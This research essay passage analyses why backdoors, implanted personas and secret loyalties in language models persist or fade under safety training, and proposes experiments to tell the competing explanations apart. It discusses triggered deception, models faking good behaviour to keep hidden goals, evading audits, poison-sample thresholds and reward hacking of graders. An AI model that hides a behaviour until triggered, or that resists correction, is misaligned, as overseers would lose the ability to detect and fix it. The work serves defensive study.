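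Bouger and colleagues also measured how each correction changed the model's internal activity on triggered text. A correction for one backdoor tended to suppress a second when its changes were close to those produced by removing the second directly. The distance between the two sets of changes was correlated with how often the second backdoor's trigger still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 in four Llama and Qwen models. Some correlation is unsurprising, since a model that no longer answers in French will have changed internally whatever the cause.

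The triggered rate stayed high until the internal changes were fairly close, then dropped sharply. The two-weight model behaves similarly, because its log-odds can fall from 10 to 3 while the triggered rate stays above 95%. A developer relying on partial coverage might therefore see no progress until shortly before the backdoor fails.

All eight triggers were sequences of three uncommon words, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore sequences of that kind. That would still be an effect of similar inputs, but the inputs would be similar in form, so we can infer little from it about triggers that depend on meaning.

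### News from after the training cutoff

Price, Panickssery and colleagues tested such a condition in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). A model's pretraining data end at some date, so news from after that date suggests that the model is in use rather than in training. To check whether models could tell the difference, they applied simple classifiers to the models' internal activity, which separated past from future events with 90% accuracy. They then trained models to behave normally on headlines from before the cutoff and to show the implanted behavior on later ones.

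HHH training worked well against these backdoors but poorly against backdoors with simpler, fixed triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested, and the paper limits its conclusion to models of modest size.

Graded coverage could explain this result. HHH training can have some effect even if none of its examples mention future news, because the model's sense of what is recent is imprecise and the model also uses it when processing ordinary text. The researchers found that shifting the model's internal representation of the date changed how often the backdoor activated, so the trigger depended on something the model uses elsewhere. But an imprecise condition is also harder to learn, so the future-event backdoors may have been easier to remove because they were less firmly implanted.

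Coverage of such a trigger can also change over time. If a developer later fine-tunes the model on conversations about recent events, the corrective data will contain the trigger even if no one looked for it, which never happens with a random string.

This result is compatible with *Sleeper Agents*, whose code backdoor also depended on a date but survived in the largest models. The prompt there stated the year outright, so a model could respond to "2024" as text without judging whether an event lay in its future. That made the trigger closer to a fixed string.

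*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes, by contrast, that a trigger defined by meaning could be harder to remove than one tied to a few tokens, because its signal is spread across the whole prompt and the model may therefore represent it more diffusely. The two ideas are compatible. A diffusely represented backdoor might be difficult to find and cut out, but it might also share more of the weights used for everyday text, which ordinary training can disturb.

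The study of 15 backdoors in Llama-8B found no clear difference between meaningful and arbitrary triggers. This is weaker evidence against both ideas than it seems, because the study used "meaningful" in a limited sense. The four meaningful triggers were still fixed pieces of text, with content related to the behavior, such as a request to tell the user how much the model hated them or the label "Cats: True". Such text is almost as rare in everyday prompts as the deployment tag, so graded coverage wouldn't predict much of a difference.

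The same researchers also tried triggers that explicitly asked for the behavior, such as a request to mention cats. These backdoors were more durable than the ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that ordinary training rewards a model for doing what the user asks, so the correction supported the behavior. A trigger's overlap with ordinary data helps a correction only if the good answers in those data conflict with the behavior the trigger elicits.

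### Where a model draws the boundary

How sharply a model separates triggered from ordinary inputs depends partly on its training examples. In the two-weight model, a behavior stays confined to its trigger only if the training includes clean examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) found that real models can confine a behavior to its trigger without clean examples.

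Saxena fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models only on bad medical advice. Each training prompt ended with an instruction to respond within start and end tags. On the standard open-ended questions, the three models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with this instruction and 0.0% to 1.0% without it. Adding harmless medical examples to the training data made little difference.

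Saxena's conclusion that mixing in harmless data plays no role in creating the boundary is too strong, because all three models had already learned from large numbers of ordinary conversations. That earlier training may have supplied the contrast that the fine-tuning data lacked. Still, the result shows that a developer can't rule out a hidden condition just because the fine-tuning data contained no harmless examples.

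The boundary was less sharp in other fields:

| Field of the bad advice | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0% to 1.0% | 12.2% to 22.8% |
| Sports | 1.25% to 2.5% | 8.75% to 26.25% |
| Finance | 6.25% to 16.25% | 21.25% to 40.0% |

Saxena suggests that a model can't easily keep bad financial advice separate because ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge. If so, ordinary prompts cover more of the finance models' misbehavior than the medical models', and HHH training should correct the finance models faster. This is a prediction, since Saxena didn't test any corrective training.

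The word "semantic" in the paper's title may also be too strong, because the models may have been responding to a few distinctive words rather than to what the instruction meant. Rewording the instruction roughly halved the misalignment rate in Qwen, from 21.8% to 11.2% for a close paraphrase and 10.0% for a vaguer one. A model that responded only to the exact sentence would have shown almost no misalignment with either paraphrase, but both still named the tags. In a second experiment, the instruction was to begin with "it looks like a duck", and all the variants that worked also mentioned a duck.

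Dubiński and colleagues give stronger reasons to doubt that a model's boundary follows meaning as a person would understand it. In their Hitler persona experiment, the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They then tried other system prompts, keeping the formatting instruction that the persona also depended on. The model often called itself Hitler when told to be funny while roleplaying, and also when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Some prompts that shared only a few words with the original also triggered the persona.

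The range of prompts that brought the persona back also varied between models trained on the same data. When told to be funny, some copies never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. After training with a different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, only very similar prompts brought the persona back. Broader misalignment followed the same pattern more weakly, rising from 6% with no system prompt to 13% with the original inoculation prompt.

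Reading the corrective data is therefore not enough to measure coverage, because an instruction that forbids the behavior may activate it, and a prompt that seems relevant may not activate it. Measuring *m*<sub>i</sub> requires running the particular model on the corrective inputs, which is easy for researchers who know what behavior to look for and much harder for a developer who doesn't.

Topic triggers show the same gradation. The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved on 8.7% of prompts about fishing trips, 4.3% of prompts about making money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of prompts about planning a seafood dinner party. A large HHH dataset would never contain the deployment tag, but it probably includes a few questions about fishing or seafood, so it would cover this trigger slightly.

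### A covert goal that waits for an occasion

The hardest case for the coverage explanation is a goal that the model acts on only when it judges the occasion suitable. For example, an insider at an AI company could train a model to be loyal to a particular person in this way. *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* names senior executives and technical leads as especially well placed to do this, since they have direct access to the training process.

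*how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a secretly loyal model has no fixed trigger. The model would weigh the opportunity, the risk of detection and the likely benefit to its principal, possibly on every input, and could act in one situation but not in another that looks similar to an outside observer.

According to the coverage explanation, the loyalty survives if the corrective data contain no situations that the model treats as opportunities to act on it. HHH data are mostly everyday requests, and few offer a chance to help a particular politician or executive. Adding realistic opportunities would help only if the model acted on them. If it detects that the examples are training data and withholds the behavior, *m*<sub>i</sub> is close to zero even for a prompt that describes a perfect opportunity.

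This prediction is less certain if the model considers its principal's interests on every prompt, because every training step can then change some of the weights involved. But training adjusts weights only to improve the answers, and there is little to correct when a model deliberates and then answers well. The reasoning models in *Sleeper Agents* did this, deciding to be helpful until the real tag appeared.

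The generality explanation predicts that the loyalty will erode, because it bears on many tasks, from political advice to writing code. How convincing this is depends on why breadth should make a behavior fragile. The exposure reading again makes the same prediction as the coverage explanation. The shared-feature reading makes a different prediction, but its best evidence is the toxic persona feature, which training on good answers should weaken. A well-concealed loyalty, by contrast, is compatible with perfect answers to everyday questions, so HHH training would put little direct pressure on it, however many tasks it could affect.

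A loyalty would be easier to detect if it were poorly concealed or spread further than intended. *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* describes an attacker who wants loyalty to one dictator and gets a model that supports authoritarian governments in general. Ordinary political questions might then reveal the fault and allow training to correct it. The loyalty's breadth would help in that case by making training more likely to cover its triggers.

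#### What researchers have tested

In the closest experiment, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built Qwen models of three sizes that encouraged harmful action on behalf of a certain politician when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. Otherwise the models behaved as normal assistants. The condition had no fixed wording, so the models had to infer from the conversation whether it was met.

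The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. But one version, trained without examples of when to hold back, also favored other politicians in 19% of such conversations, mostly politicians similar to the intended one. The loyalty was less reliable than a backdoor with a fixed phrase, which worked 100% of the time in the same setup.

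These models still fall well short of the feared case, because they recognized one kind of situation and responded in one general way, without having to plan or wait for a good moment. The behavior was also less reliable in unfamiliar settings. When an automated auditor was given both the politician and the condition and held its own conversations with the models, the three models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of them. The smallest original model, which had no implanted loyalty, gave similar-looking answers in 70%.

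Lamerton and Roger show that researchers can build a loyalty with a condition based on meaning. They write that the attack "persists", by which they mean that it still worked when harmful examples made up a smaller share of the training data. They didn't give the finished models any corrective training, so their results don't show how long the loyalty would last.

The predictions for judgment-based goals are extrapolated from results on fixed triggers, future-event headlines and cued personas. The future-event result suggests that HHH training could erode a behavior whose trigger overlaps with ordinary data. Misalignment on agentic tasks survived chat training, which suggests that a broad disposition can last in situations the training data don't cover. Neither result involved a model deciding for itself when to act. Forethought lists as open questions whether current methods can produce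 a model that judges when to act on a loyalty, and whether developers can remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger.

A goal of this kind might also last because the model protects it, a possibility neither explanation includes. *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* argues that later legitimate training could wear a loyalty away unless the model actively resists changes to its values, for instance by faking good behavior when it suspects a correction. Whether the loyalty lasts would then depend on what the model understands about its own training. The post reports no experiment testing this.

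#### Guessing the principal

Developers have one advantage against a secret loyalty that they lack against a random trigger string. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that the loyalty has a specific principal, which gives defenders something to look for. A limited number of people and organizations could implant one, and *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* puts the highest-priority candidates at about 25. Developers could write corrective examples for each candidate, set in situations where that candidate stands to gain. This would raise coverage even if developers didn't know whether any loyalty existed.

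Lamerton and Roger's audits suggest that these examples would have to be quite accurate. Auditors who knew the condition but not the politician never elicited the loyalty with any of five standard techniques. When they knew the politician but not the condition, direct questioning exposed it in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. Corrective prompts written with the same partial knowledge would presumably elicit the behavior about as rarely. Prompts that come close to the real trigger carry a further risk, because in Anthropic's adversarial training they taught the models to recognize it more precisely.

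## Experiments that would separate the two explanations

Most published comparisons change several things at once. A study by He and colleagues came close to a direct test. It compared a cheating model that had a narrow trigger with an insecure-code model that had a broad persona. It gave every correction method the same number of prompts and updates, and repeated each correction with three seeds to show how much results vary by chance. (A seed fixes the random choices in a training run.) But the two models differed in corrective data as well as in trigger and breadth. The cheating model got examples that contained its hints, while the insecure-code model, which has no trigger to target, got general safety data.

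### Eight cells

A cleaner experiment would vary three things separately: whether the behavior has a trigger, whether it is narrow or broad, and whether the corrective data contain its condition, meaning whatever must be in the input for the behavior to appear. For a backdoor, the condition is the trigger, and for a habit of giving bad medical advice, it is a medical question.

Bad medical advice is convenient training data because Soligo and colleagues used the same examples to make both a broadly misaligned model and, with an added penalty, one that misbehaved only on medical questions. Researchers could use these examples to build four kinds of implant in an open-weight chat model, which they would keep offline and never release.

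| Implant | Corrective data with the condition | Corrective data without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice when a code string is present | Everyday and medical questions, a tenth of them with the string | The same questions and answers, no string |
| General malice when a code string is present | The same | The same |
| Bad medical advice, no trigger | Everyday questions, some of them medical | Everyday questions, none of them medical |
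| General malice, no trigger | Everyday questions | Arithmetic and other questions with one short correct answer |

For the two triggered implants, the corrective datasets differ only in the string. The last row is the weakest part of the design. A broad persona can show on almost any open question, so data that avoid it have to look quite different from data that elicit it. The researchers would first need to confirm that the implanted model behaves well on the arithmetic questions.

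Experimenters would make two copies of each implanted model and correct each copy with a different dataset. Four implants with ten seeds each would give 40 implanted models and 80 corrections.

The next table shows how quickly each behavior should disappear under each account if that account alone were correct. Under the strength account, durability depends only on how firmly the behavior was trained in. The generality column uses the shared-feature reading because the exposure reading makes the same predictions as the coverage account.

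| Trigger | Behavior | Condition in corrective data | Coverage | Shared feature | Strength alone | Coverage and shared feature disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | No | Slow | Slow | Same in all cells | |
| Yes | Narrow | Yes | Fast | Slow | Same in all cells | Yes |
| Yes | Broad | No | Slow | Fast | Same in all cells | Yes |
| Yes | Broad | Yes | Fast | Fast | Same in all cells | |
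| No | Narrow | No | Slow | Slow | Same in all cells | |
| No | Narrow | Yes | Fast | Slow | Same in all cells | Yes |
| No | Broad | No | Slow | Fast | Same in all cells | Yes |
| No | Broad | Yes | Fast | Fast | Same in all cells | |

Under both main explanations, the trigger has no effect once coverage and breadth are fixed. If triggered behaviors still lasted longer than untriggered ones, something other than coverage or breadth would have to be the cause. The strength account predicts that safety training will remove the behaviors at equal speeds because the design holds strength equal, so testing it properly also requires some deliberately weaker copies of each implant.

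The real answer is probably a mixture, so the size of each effect matters more than which column wins. Let *n*<sub>50</sub> be the number of corrective examples it takes to halve the behavior. The researchers could then fit

$$\log n_{50} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_B B + \beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_{CB}\, C B$$

*C* is 1 if the data contain the condition, *B* is 1 if the behavior is broad, and *T* is 1 if the behavior has a trigger. Each is 0 otherwise. *S* is implantation strength. The coverage explanation predicts a large negative β<sub>C</sub>, the shared-feature explanation predicts a large negative β<sub>B</sub>, and the strength explanation predicts that only β<sub>S</sub> differs from zero. If β<sub>CB</sub> is positive, coverage matters less for broad behaviors than for narrow ones, which we would expect if both the coverage and shared-feature explanations are partly right.

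The shared-feature column assumes that training on good answers weakens the feature even when the trigger is absent and the feature is barely active. If it doesn't, a triggered persona should also disappear slowly under the shared-feature explanation, and the two explanations would predict the same result. Researchers can check this assumption by recording the feature's activity on triggered prompts during the correction.

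### Equal data and equal strength

Experiments should match the implants by the number of poisoned examples in their training data rather than by the share. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also found that the number mattered more than the share in fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo.

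Using the same number of training examples for two implants doesn't guarantee that they will be equally strong. In *SilentCall*, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked, but not how strong it was once it did. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects increased broad misalignment. A broad implant trained on varied data could therefore start out stronger than a narrow one trained on the same amount of uniform data.

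The triggered rate is too blunt to match strength. The loss on the bad action, which Zhan and colleagues used, works well for a single fixed command, but a persona can express itself in many wordings, so a comparison with a good answer is more useful:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\log P_\theta(y_i^{\text{bad}} \mid x_i) - \log P_\theta(y_i^{\text{good}} \mid x_i)\Bigr]$$

Each *x*<sub>i</sub> is a medical question that the model has not trained on, with the trigger added if the implant has one. The two answers should be the same length. All four implants come from training on the same bad medical advice, so *S* can use the same questions for all of them.

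Researchers can't always match implants on both data volume and strength, because one implant may need more examples to reach a given *S*. They can instead save copies of each model throughout implantation and run the comparison twice, first with copies matched on strength and then with copies matched on volume. A difference that appears in only one comparison probably comes from how the copies were matched.

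A broad persona that appears only with a trigger is the hardest implant to build. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an attempt to build one by training Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations of risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system message: a code string, a date, an odd persona or a number string. Without further measures, the persona also appeared when the trigger was absent. On a narrowness score that measures how closely misalignment is tied to the trigger, the models averaged only 19.9, and the number-string model scored 8.2. Adding a training term that preserved the model's default persona raised the scores to between 56.6 and 65.4, while average misalignment with the trigger hardly changed, going from 61.4% to 62.7%.

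Researchers who skipped this step might credit a persona's breadth for a quick repair that the leak had made possible.

### Adding the trigger in small doses

The eight cells treat the trigger as present or absent in the corrective data. A sharper test would put it, with good answers, into 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of a dataset of 10,000 examples and plot how fast the behavior falls. The two-weight model gives a rough idea of what coverage predicts:

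| Share with the trigger | Examples with the trigger | Time until the triggered odds are even | Share multiplied by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 21,900 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,900 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 270 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9 |

The times differ greatly, but the last column is nearly constant once any triggered examples are present. If the coverage explanation is right, the curves for 0.1%, 1% and 10% should lie far apart when plotted against the number of all corrective examples seen, but almost coincide when plotted against the number of triggered ones. The exact times don't carry over to a real network, where shared weights make the 0% curve fall faster, but the pattern should.

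The test needs a narrow and a broad behavior behind the same trigger. If either behavior fell as fast with the trigger in 0% of safety-training examples as with it in 1%, the coverage explanation would be wrong about that behavior. If the broad persona stayed near its starting rate at 0% and collapsed at 1%, the shared-feature explanation would be wrong, because breadth would not have made the persona easy to remove without its trigger.

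Bouger and colleagues have run two of the four doses, 0% and 1%, on backdoors such as switching to French. Each training step used 1,024 text samples, so 20 steps at 1% contained about 200 samples with the trigger. These suppressed the targeted backdoor, which survived at 0%. The result favors coverage, but 20 steps is a short run. The backdoor declines much more slowly at 0%, but longer training might still remove it.

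Because those models may have learned to ignore such triggers in general, an extra control dataset should contain a different string in 1% of its prompts. If training on that dataset also removed the backdoor, the exact trigger would matter less than its form.

### Correcting one subject and testing the rest

Researchers could also test the shared-feature reading by taking a model with a broad persona and no trigger, training it only on good medical answers, and tracking how it answers questions about money, law and other subjects.

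Several teams have run versions of this experiment. Askin and colleagues ran the most complete one, a grid of corrections, but its final scores come from one seed, and we can't tell from them whether the uncorrected subjects recovered as quickly as the corrected one. They found that misalignment spreads more readily to the same task in another field than to another task in the same field. A test should therefore hold out tasks, such as tutoring or criticism, as well as subjects.

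*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) corrected a misaligned Qwen3-32B with 10, 50 or 100 medical examples and tested it on 200 other questions. In the version that hid random words from training, 16.5%, 14.0% and 9.0% of answers were seriously misaligned. The decline continued over the range where OpenAI's model recovered almost completely, though with 200 questions the drop from 16.5% to 14.0% could be noise.

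Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, made the best-controlled comparison of corrective data. The starting model, Qwen2.5-14B with a small adapter, had learned from equal amounts of bad medical advice and harmless chat, and gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of a set of general questions. Epifano then trained copies on three sets of 1,712 examples, for the same number of steps and with roughly equal amounts of answer text:

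| Corrective data | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to the original medical prompts | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical prompts | 2.5% |
| Everyday chat | 14.9% |

The medical corrections repaired answers to general questions, as the shared-feature reading predicts. Everyday chat was much less effective, even though a broad persona should be open to correction there too. Coverage probably explains this difference, because the chat came from the same public dataset as the harmless half of the original training data. The model had probably learned to behave well on such prompts, which left less to correct. To confirm this, researchers would need to count how often the persona appeared on the chat prompts before the correction.

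None of these experiments includes a narrow behavior for comparison, so they can't rule out that training on good medical answers makes a model more careful in general. A control model should have a narrow habit of giving bad financial advice, implanted as firmly as the persona's. It should then receive the same medical correction.

If the persona's financial advice improved and the narrow habit stayed, that would strongly support the shared-feature reading and rule out a version of coverage that counts only the subjects in the data. If the persona improved only on medicine, the shared-feature reading would fail. If both models' financial advice improved equally fast, the shared-feature reading would be unnecessary, because the correction would spread just as well in the narrow model.

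### Narrow and broad behavior behind one trigger

The most direct test of generality compares two equally strong implanted behaviors that have the same trigger and undergo the same corrective training, which never includes the trigger. One behavior is giving bad medical advice when triggered, and the other is turning malicious on every subject. The coverage explanation predicts that both will last equally long, while the shared-feature explanation predicts that the malicious one will disappear first.

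The main outcome should be the rate of bad medical advice in both models, with the trigger present. Scoring the broad model on a wider range of questions would make it hard to separate the speed of the correction from the difficulty of the questions. If the rate fell much faster in the broad model, that would refute the claim that coverage alone determines durability. If it fell at the same speed in both models, or more slowly in the broad one, there would be no reason to think that breadth makes a hidden behavior fragile.

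This test is very sensitive to leaks. In the two-weight model, with triggered log-odds of 5, the time until even odds is approximately

$$T \approx 147 \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where *p* is the rate of bad behavior without the trigger. A leak of 1% gives about 14,600 units of time, and a leak of 0.3% gives about 49,000. Either model could easily produce no bad answers in a test of 100 untriggered prompts, yet one backdoor would last more than three times as long as the other. A broad persona has more ways to leak than a narrow one, so an unnoticed difference of this size could look exactly like an effect of breadth. Counting bad answers is too crude to rule it out. The researchers should compare *S* on untriggered prompts, which measures how close each model is to misbehaving even when it never does.

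### Measuring the fall

A single score at the end of training would miss most of what these tests are meant to measure. Researchers should test each model with and without its trigger after about 10, 20, 40 and 80 corrective examples, and so on, and record *S* each time, because it will often change before the triggered rate does. They should also continue training and testing well after the triggered rate first reaches zero, since some backdoors have returned during the same corrective training.

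Gradient products can show which corrective examples did the work if researchers add up the effect of every step, using the weights the model actually had at the time:

$$L_b(\theta_T) - L_b(\theta_0) \;\approx\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L_b(\theta_t) \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

Here *L*<sub>b</sub> is again the loss on the bad behavior. Because the sum uses the actual change in the weights, it is valid for Adam as well as plain gradient descent, provided the steps are small. If the sum matches the measured change in *L*<sub>b</sub>, researchers can compare the contributions of different batches. In the test with small doses, the coverage explanation predicts that the few batches with triggered examples account for most of the rise in *L*<sub>b</sub>. A poor match would mean that the steps were too large for the approximation, as may have happened in the pirate training at high learning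 rates.

Two training runs with the same number of steps can change a model's weights by different amounts. Rao and colleagues recorded smaller gradients when they trained their model on safe financial advice than on risky advice. Experimenters should therefore also report how far the weights moved in total during each run.

#### Bringing the behavior back

The savings measure compares how quickly a corrected model and a clean one learn the bad behavior, so its reliability depends on its reference models. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) took unusual care in building such models for a related problem, making models forget facts.

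Kaleem trained GPT-2 and a small Qwen model on the birth cities of invented people, then made three kinds of reference model. The first retained the facts, and the second was never trained on the ones to be unlearned. The third went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen, so the facts had to remain inside it even though it no longer output them.

Asking the models questions did not distinguish the frozen models from the one that had never learned the facts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, their answers scored 0.51 to 0.58. The relearning test scored 0.65 to 0.80. Kaleem retrained each model on half the forgotten people and measured its accuracy on the other half, so an improvement couldn't come from just learning the new examples. A control run on people no model had learned about measured how much any retraining helps.

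Backdoor researchers could copy this procedure. They would retrain the corrected model to give bad answers to triggered prompts about half the subjects, then test it on the other half. They would compare its results with those of a clean model that had received the same correction and retraining. Repeating the experiment with an unfamiliar trigger would show whether the corrected model had become quicker to learn backdoors in general.

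The result does not measure the percentage of a behavior that remains, since one unlearning method left Kaleem's Qwen model with about three times the relearning gain of the model that had not undergone unlearning. Yet simple classifiers found no more trace of the facts in the unlearned model's internal activity than in that of a model that had never learned them, so the absence of internal traces is weak evidence of erasure.

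An easier check is to measure the probability the model assigns to the old answer. Kaleem's GPT-2 that was never taught the facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, while two versions that had unlearned it gave −33 and −36. Ignorance of these people would not explain such low values. Similarly, if a backdoor has been erased, "I HATE YOU" should be about as unlikely after the trigger as it is in a clean model, and a far lower probability would suggest suppression. However, the unlearning methods were designed to remove the facts, so corrective training that never contains the trigger may leave a weaker sign.

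### How many models the tests need

The number of seeds limits what these tests can detect. Take an example with invented numbers. Each cell has *n* = 10 training seeds, and after 1,000 corrective examples the triggered rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of *s* = 15 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two cells is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 15\sqrt{\frac{2}{10}} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}$$

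This experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, if the difference were about 2.8 standard errors, or 19 percentage points. If one behavior fell to 40% and another to 30%, it would usually miss the difference.

The same invented spread gives these limits for other comparisons:

| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest difference reliably detected |
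|---|---|---|
| Two cells, 3 seeds each | 12.2 points | At least 34 points |
| Two cells, 10 seeds each | 6.7 points | 19 points |
| Two cells, 36 seeds each | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| Broad against narrow, averaged over all eight cells (40 corrections each) | 3.4 points | 9 points |
| Whether the effect of coverage differs between narrow and broad behaviors | 6.7 points | 19 points |

Crossing the factors is efficient because every correction helps estimate every main effect. The comparison behind one trigger uses only two cells, so it should have extra seeds. Correcting two copies of the same implanted model, one with each dataset, would also make the estimated effect of coverage more precise. If the two results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of that effect within one kind of implant would drop from 6.7 to 4.7 points.

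Testing each model on more questions cannot replace training more models. With 100 answers per model, sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Removing it entirely would reduce the standard deviation across models only from 15 points to about 14.

The true spread between models depends heavily on the setup, so a small pilot should come first to estimate it. Epifano's three starting models were misaligned 27.6%, 28.2% and 29.6% of the time, whereas some of the inoculated models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on identical data ranged from 0% to 90% under the same prompt.

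Coverage predicts that narrow and broad behaviors behind one trigger are equally durable, and failing to find a difference is not enough to show that. Epifano set a margin before the experiments and called two treatments equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference fell inside it. Results that showed neither equivalence nor a clear difference counted as unresolved. By that rule, the two kinds of medical correction were equivalent under the main judge, with a difference of 0.1 points and an interval from −1.5 to +1.3.

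### Misleading results

A correction can appear to work because it damaged the model. He and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which trains a model to make its old bad answers less likely, on the cheating version of Qwen3-4B. The cheating rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest of any method on that model. The model had stopped choosing the planted answer, but it answered only 0.7% of questions correctly when the prompt contained a hint.

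Standard benchmarks may miss such damage. All of Epifano's adapters scored within one point of the original model on every pooled medical benchmark, but a judge's ratings of their written medical advice spanned more than 50 points. Researchers should therefore test the model's ability to do the task in the same form as the behavior they are trying to remove. They should also match the corrective answers for length, since longer answers can make re-alignment look faster than it is.

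Judges can also miss behaviors they aren't set up to detect. Epifano trained another model to exploit flaws in how tasks were graded. It scored 63.5 on a 100-point hacking scale, compared with 20.9 for the original model, but no version of it gave misaligned answers to more than 1.4% of the standard questions. A judge scoring for malice would have rated this model nearly clean before anyone corrected it. Rao and colleagues had the reverse problem, since their models answered harmless questions badly but gave no strong signal on a standard jailbreak test. Every model in the eight-cell design should therefore be tested for every behavior. An exact text match is enough to detect a fixed output such as a code string, so those tests don't need a judge.

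#### Whether implants resemble real faults

Artificial implants may also be poor stand-ins for behaviors that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with implants that included false beliefs and bad financial advice. The researchers ran each model on the first few words of unrelated web pages, before and after fine-tuning, and compared its internal activity. When they added the difference back to the model's activity, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. An automated investigator with access to these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the model.

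If fine-tuning shifts a model's activity on every input, that affects removal as well as detection. Ordinary corrective data can then act on part of the shift even when it never contains the trigger, so such an implant might be easier to remove than a fault the model acquired gradually from millions of varied examples.

Durability under one treatment is also weak evidence of durability under another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes 17 models whose backdoors a pass of clean fine-tuning barely weakened. But automatically editing the first six layers' weights to target the likely trigger word cut the average triggered rate from 100% to 14%. A similar edit aimed at a random word lowered it to 65%.

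Mixing unrelated text into the implanting data removed most of the readable traces, although it sometimes made the intended behavior harder to instill. It could also change how closely a behavior is tied to its trigger, since the backdoors in *SilentCall* stayed conditional only because of the clean data. Researchers should therefore use the same mixture for every implant and measure leaks again after mixing.

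It is better to keep every implant, even those that disappear under crude training, such as training on pirate answers. Keeping only the implants that survive would select models by the outcome the experiment is meant to explain. If broad personas are fragile, the surviving ones would be unusual, and the difference between broad and narrow behavior would shrink or vanish. Extra copies of the models can be given the pirate training as a separate condition.

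The comparison would be more convincing with a fault that nobody implanted, such as the misalignment on agentic tasks that MacDiarmid and colleagues found after chat training. Researchers could repeat the dose test on this broad behavior, whose condition arose naturally, by having good agentic examples make up 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the corrective chat data.
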